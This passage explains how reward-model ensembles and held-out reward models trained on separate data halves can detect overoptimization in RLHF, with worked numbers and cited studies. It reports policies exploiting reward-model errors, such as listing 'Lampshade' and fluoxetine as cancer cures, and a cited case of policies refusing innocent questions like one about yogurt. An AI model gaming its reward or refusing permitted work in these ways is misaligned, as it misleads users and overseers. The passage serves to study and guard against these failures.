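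In one of the paper's examples, a policy trained with a weak subtraction penalty was asked which herbs could cure cancer, and its list included "Lampshade" and the antidepressant fluoxetine. The ensemble scored this answer 3.1 and the human-preferred answer, which warned against using herbs to cure cancer, 0.65. The uncertainties were similar, at 0.27 and 0.25. Taking the minimum would lower the bad answer's score to about 2.8, or to about 2.2 if the developer first tripled the standard deviation to correct for the 90% subsamples. The bad answer would still outscore the preferred one in both cases, because all the members overrated it.

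### Training on one half and checking with the other

A developer can use one reward model as an independent check instead of combining it with others. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early large test of this design at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies against a "train" model from the first half and scored the responses with "test" models from the second.

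The reward models and policies came in the same seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series of experiments, all seven policies were trained against the largest train model. In the other, each policy was trained against the train model of its own size. All seven test models scored every policy, giving 49 combinations in each series.

Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, Bai and colleagues first subtracted each model's average score on the same several thousand held-out samples. The train and test models' scores agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples, the train model's scores became higher than the test model's because the policy had begun to exploit errors that the test model did not share. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter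 model.

The 150,000 figure applies to reward models trained on half the data. For a simple average, halving the data raises the standard deviation of the error by about 40%, so a model trained on all 140,000 comparisons might withstand more optimization. But a developer who trains the final reward model on all the data no longer has an independent half to check it against.

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used a similar test to compare two kinds of reward model. They trained two ordinary models with 3 billion parameters on disjoint sets of 10,000 comparisons. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 256 responses, selected the one that model A scored highest, and checked how model B scored it. They normalized the mean and variance of each model's scores.

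The alternative, a compositional model, uses a language model to rate 13 features of a response, such as factuality and level of detail. It then combines these ratings and the response's length using fitted coefficients. Only the coefficients depend on the preference data, so two models fitted to different halves can differ much less.

The scores of the two ordinary models moved apart as the number of responses grew, and the gap was much wider than for the compositional models. Go and colleagues plot the gap but do not state its size. Swapping the roles of A and B gave the same result. When they varied the training data from 100 to 10,000 comparisons, pairs of compositional models became consistent after about 500, while the ordinary models agreed poorly, especially on small datasets. Because of its cost, they tested the version with GPT-3.5 features on at most 16 responses per prompt.

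### What agreement between halves can hide

Reward models trained on separate halves of the data can agree without being accurate. A model that scored responses by word count would need no training data, so two copies would agree perfectly, but it would judge quality poorly. In another test, Go and colleagues trained compositional and ordinary models on labels from a "gold" reward model, itself trained on a larger and more varied dataset, and compared their scores with the gold scores. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, the compositional models' average scores had rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 with the gold scores, compared with 0.67 on one dataset and 0.06 on another for ordinary models. The more consistent models were also better in this experiment, but showing this required the gold scores.

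A simple calculation shows how much a check can miss. Suppose the variance of model A's scores is 1, with 0.5 coming from true quality, 0.3 from errors that A shares with model B, and 0.2 from A's separate errors. Model B has the same three parts, and all of them are independent and normally distributed. If A selects the best of 256 responses, the averages for the selected response, measured from an ordinary response, are:

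- 2.83 according to A
- 2.26 according to B
- 1.41 in true quality.

The gap between the models is 0.57, but A overstates the quality by about 1.4. The gap captures only 40% of this overstatement because B shares the other 60%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls the gap between the optimized model's score and a held-out model's score the degree of overoptimization. When the two models are trained on halves of one dataset, the gap is better treated as a lower estimate.

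The gap also grows with n in this example even though true quality keeps rising, so a gap alone isn't a reason to stop. A fall in the checking model's score is a stronger warning. Differences in scale can also create a gap, since a checking model trained on much less data may give smaller score differences, and subtracting its average score does not correct this.

Bai and colleagues warn that their experiments "are not conclusive" because the train and test models may fail in the same way. The models shared more than the backbone's pretraining text. All of them had also trained on preferences derived from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before seeing the human comparisons. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the human data early in the project. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons. If the researchers randomly assigned individual comparisons, rather than whole conversations,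 to the two halves of the data, about 88% of such conversations would have appeared in both.

Some faults came from how Anthropic collected the data. In the harmlessness task, people chose the more harmful of two responses, so the data taught the reward models what to avoid but little about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Early policies learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A random half of the same data would have the same gap, so a reward model trained on it would probably have scored those recommendations highly too.

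A different reward model can expose this sort of error. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained on Anthropic's dialogue data to balance several objectives, including harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight, the policies refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a held-out reward model penalized them.

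A reward model trained on another dataset may reflect different preferences, which makes its scores harder to interpret when it is used as a check. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), one reward model guided a language model's choice of words and another, trained on different human preferences, evaluated the result. The gains were smaller for a pair of reward models that disagreed more often, which the paper attributes to a greater mismatch in preferences. A low score from the second model could therefore mean overoptimization or different preferences. Checking with a model trained on the other random half of the same dataset avoids this ambiguity but misses more shared errors, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

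### Keeping the checking model out of training

The checking model is useful because the policy has not adapted to the errors specific to that model. Suppose the developer in the numerical example averages A and B and uses the average to select the best of 256 responses. True quality improves slightly, from 1.41 to 1.49, because the average is more accurate than A alone. But A and B now each give the selected response a score of 2.68 on average. With no gap between their scores, the developer can no longer use B to detect overestimation, although both models still overstate the quality by about 1.2.

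A checking model can also influence the policy indirectly. If the developer uses it to choose λ, decide when to stop training, or pick the best of several policies, the resulting policy will tend to be one that this model overrates. A fair final evaluation then needs a third part of the data or new human judgements.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also separates data, for similar reasons. It studies how a strong reward model learns from a weaker one's labels. It divides each training set equally between the two models, so the weaker model labels comparisons it was not trained on. In the largest dataset, each model gets 57,698 comparisons.

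*PAVE* (2026), a method for training robots, uses both halves of its data for training and scoring. It trains a critic, a model that estimates how well an attempt at a task will turn out, on each half and uses it to score the attempts in the other half. On a separate test set, these critics had an average error of 0.048, compared with 0.054 for a critic trained on the attempts it had to score. Five critics, each trained on four-fifths of the data, did only slightly better, at 0.047. A reward model developer could likewise train a reward model on each half, optimize one policy against each model, and check each policy with the other model, as long as the model used to check a policy doesn't influence that policy's training.

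Separating the data doesn't always improve the policy. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) presents a cautious policy that first learns a compact description of people's preferences and then estimates the uncertainty of the reward. The theory calls for separate data in the two steps, but in simulations the policy did best when both steps used all the data. The paper's other experiments then used no split. The split here reduced the data available to each step of the method, whereas data set aside for a checking model helps show whether the finished policy can be trusted.

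Bai and colleagues regard human comparisons of policies from different stages of training as the rigorous test, but used split reward models because human feedback is slower and more expensive. When they ran such comparisons for a later policy, they found that its reward model had substantially overestimated how often people would prefer the improved versions. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy added only one response to an existing conversation during training, while in the human test the competing policies had also written all the earlier responses. Using a checking model only on the training prompts would not reveal this difference, so the developer should also use it to score whole conversations written by the policy.
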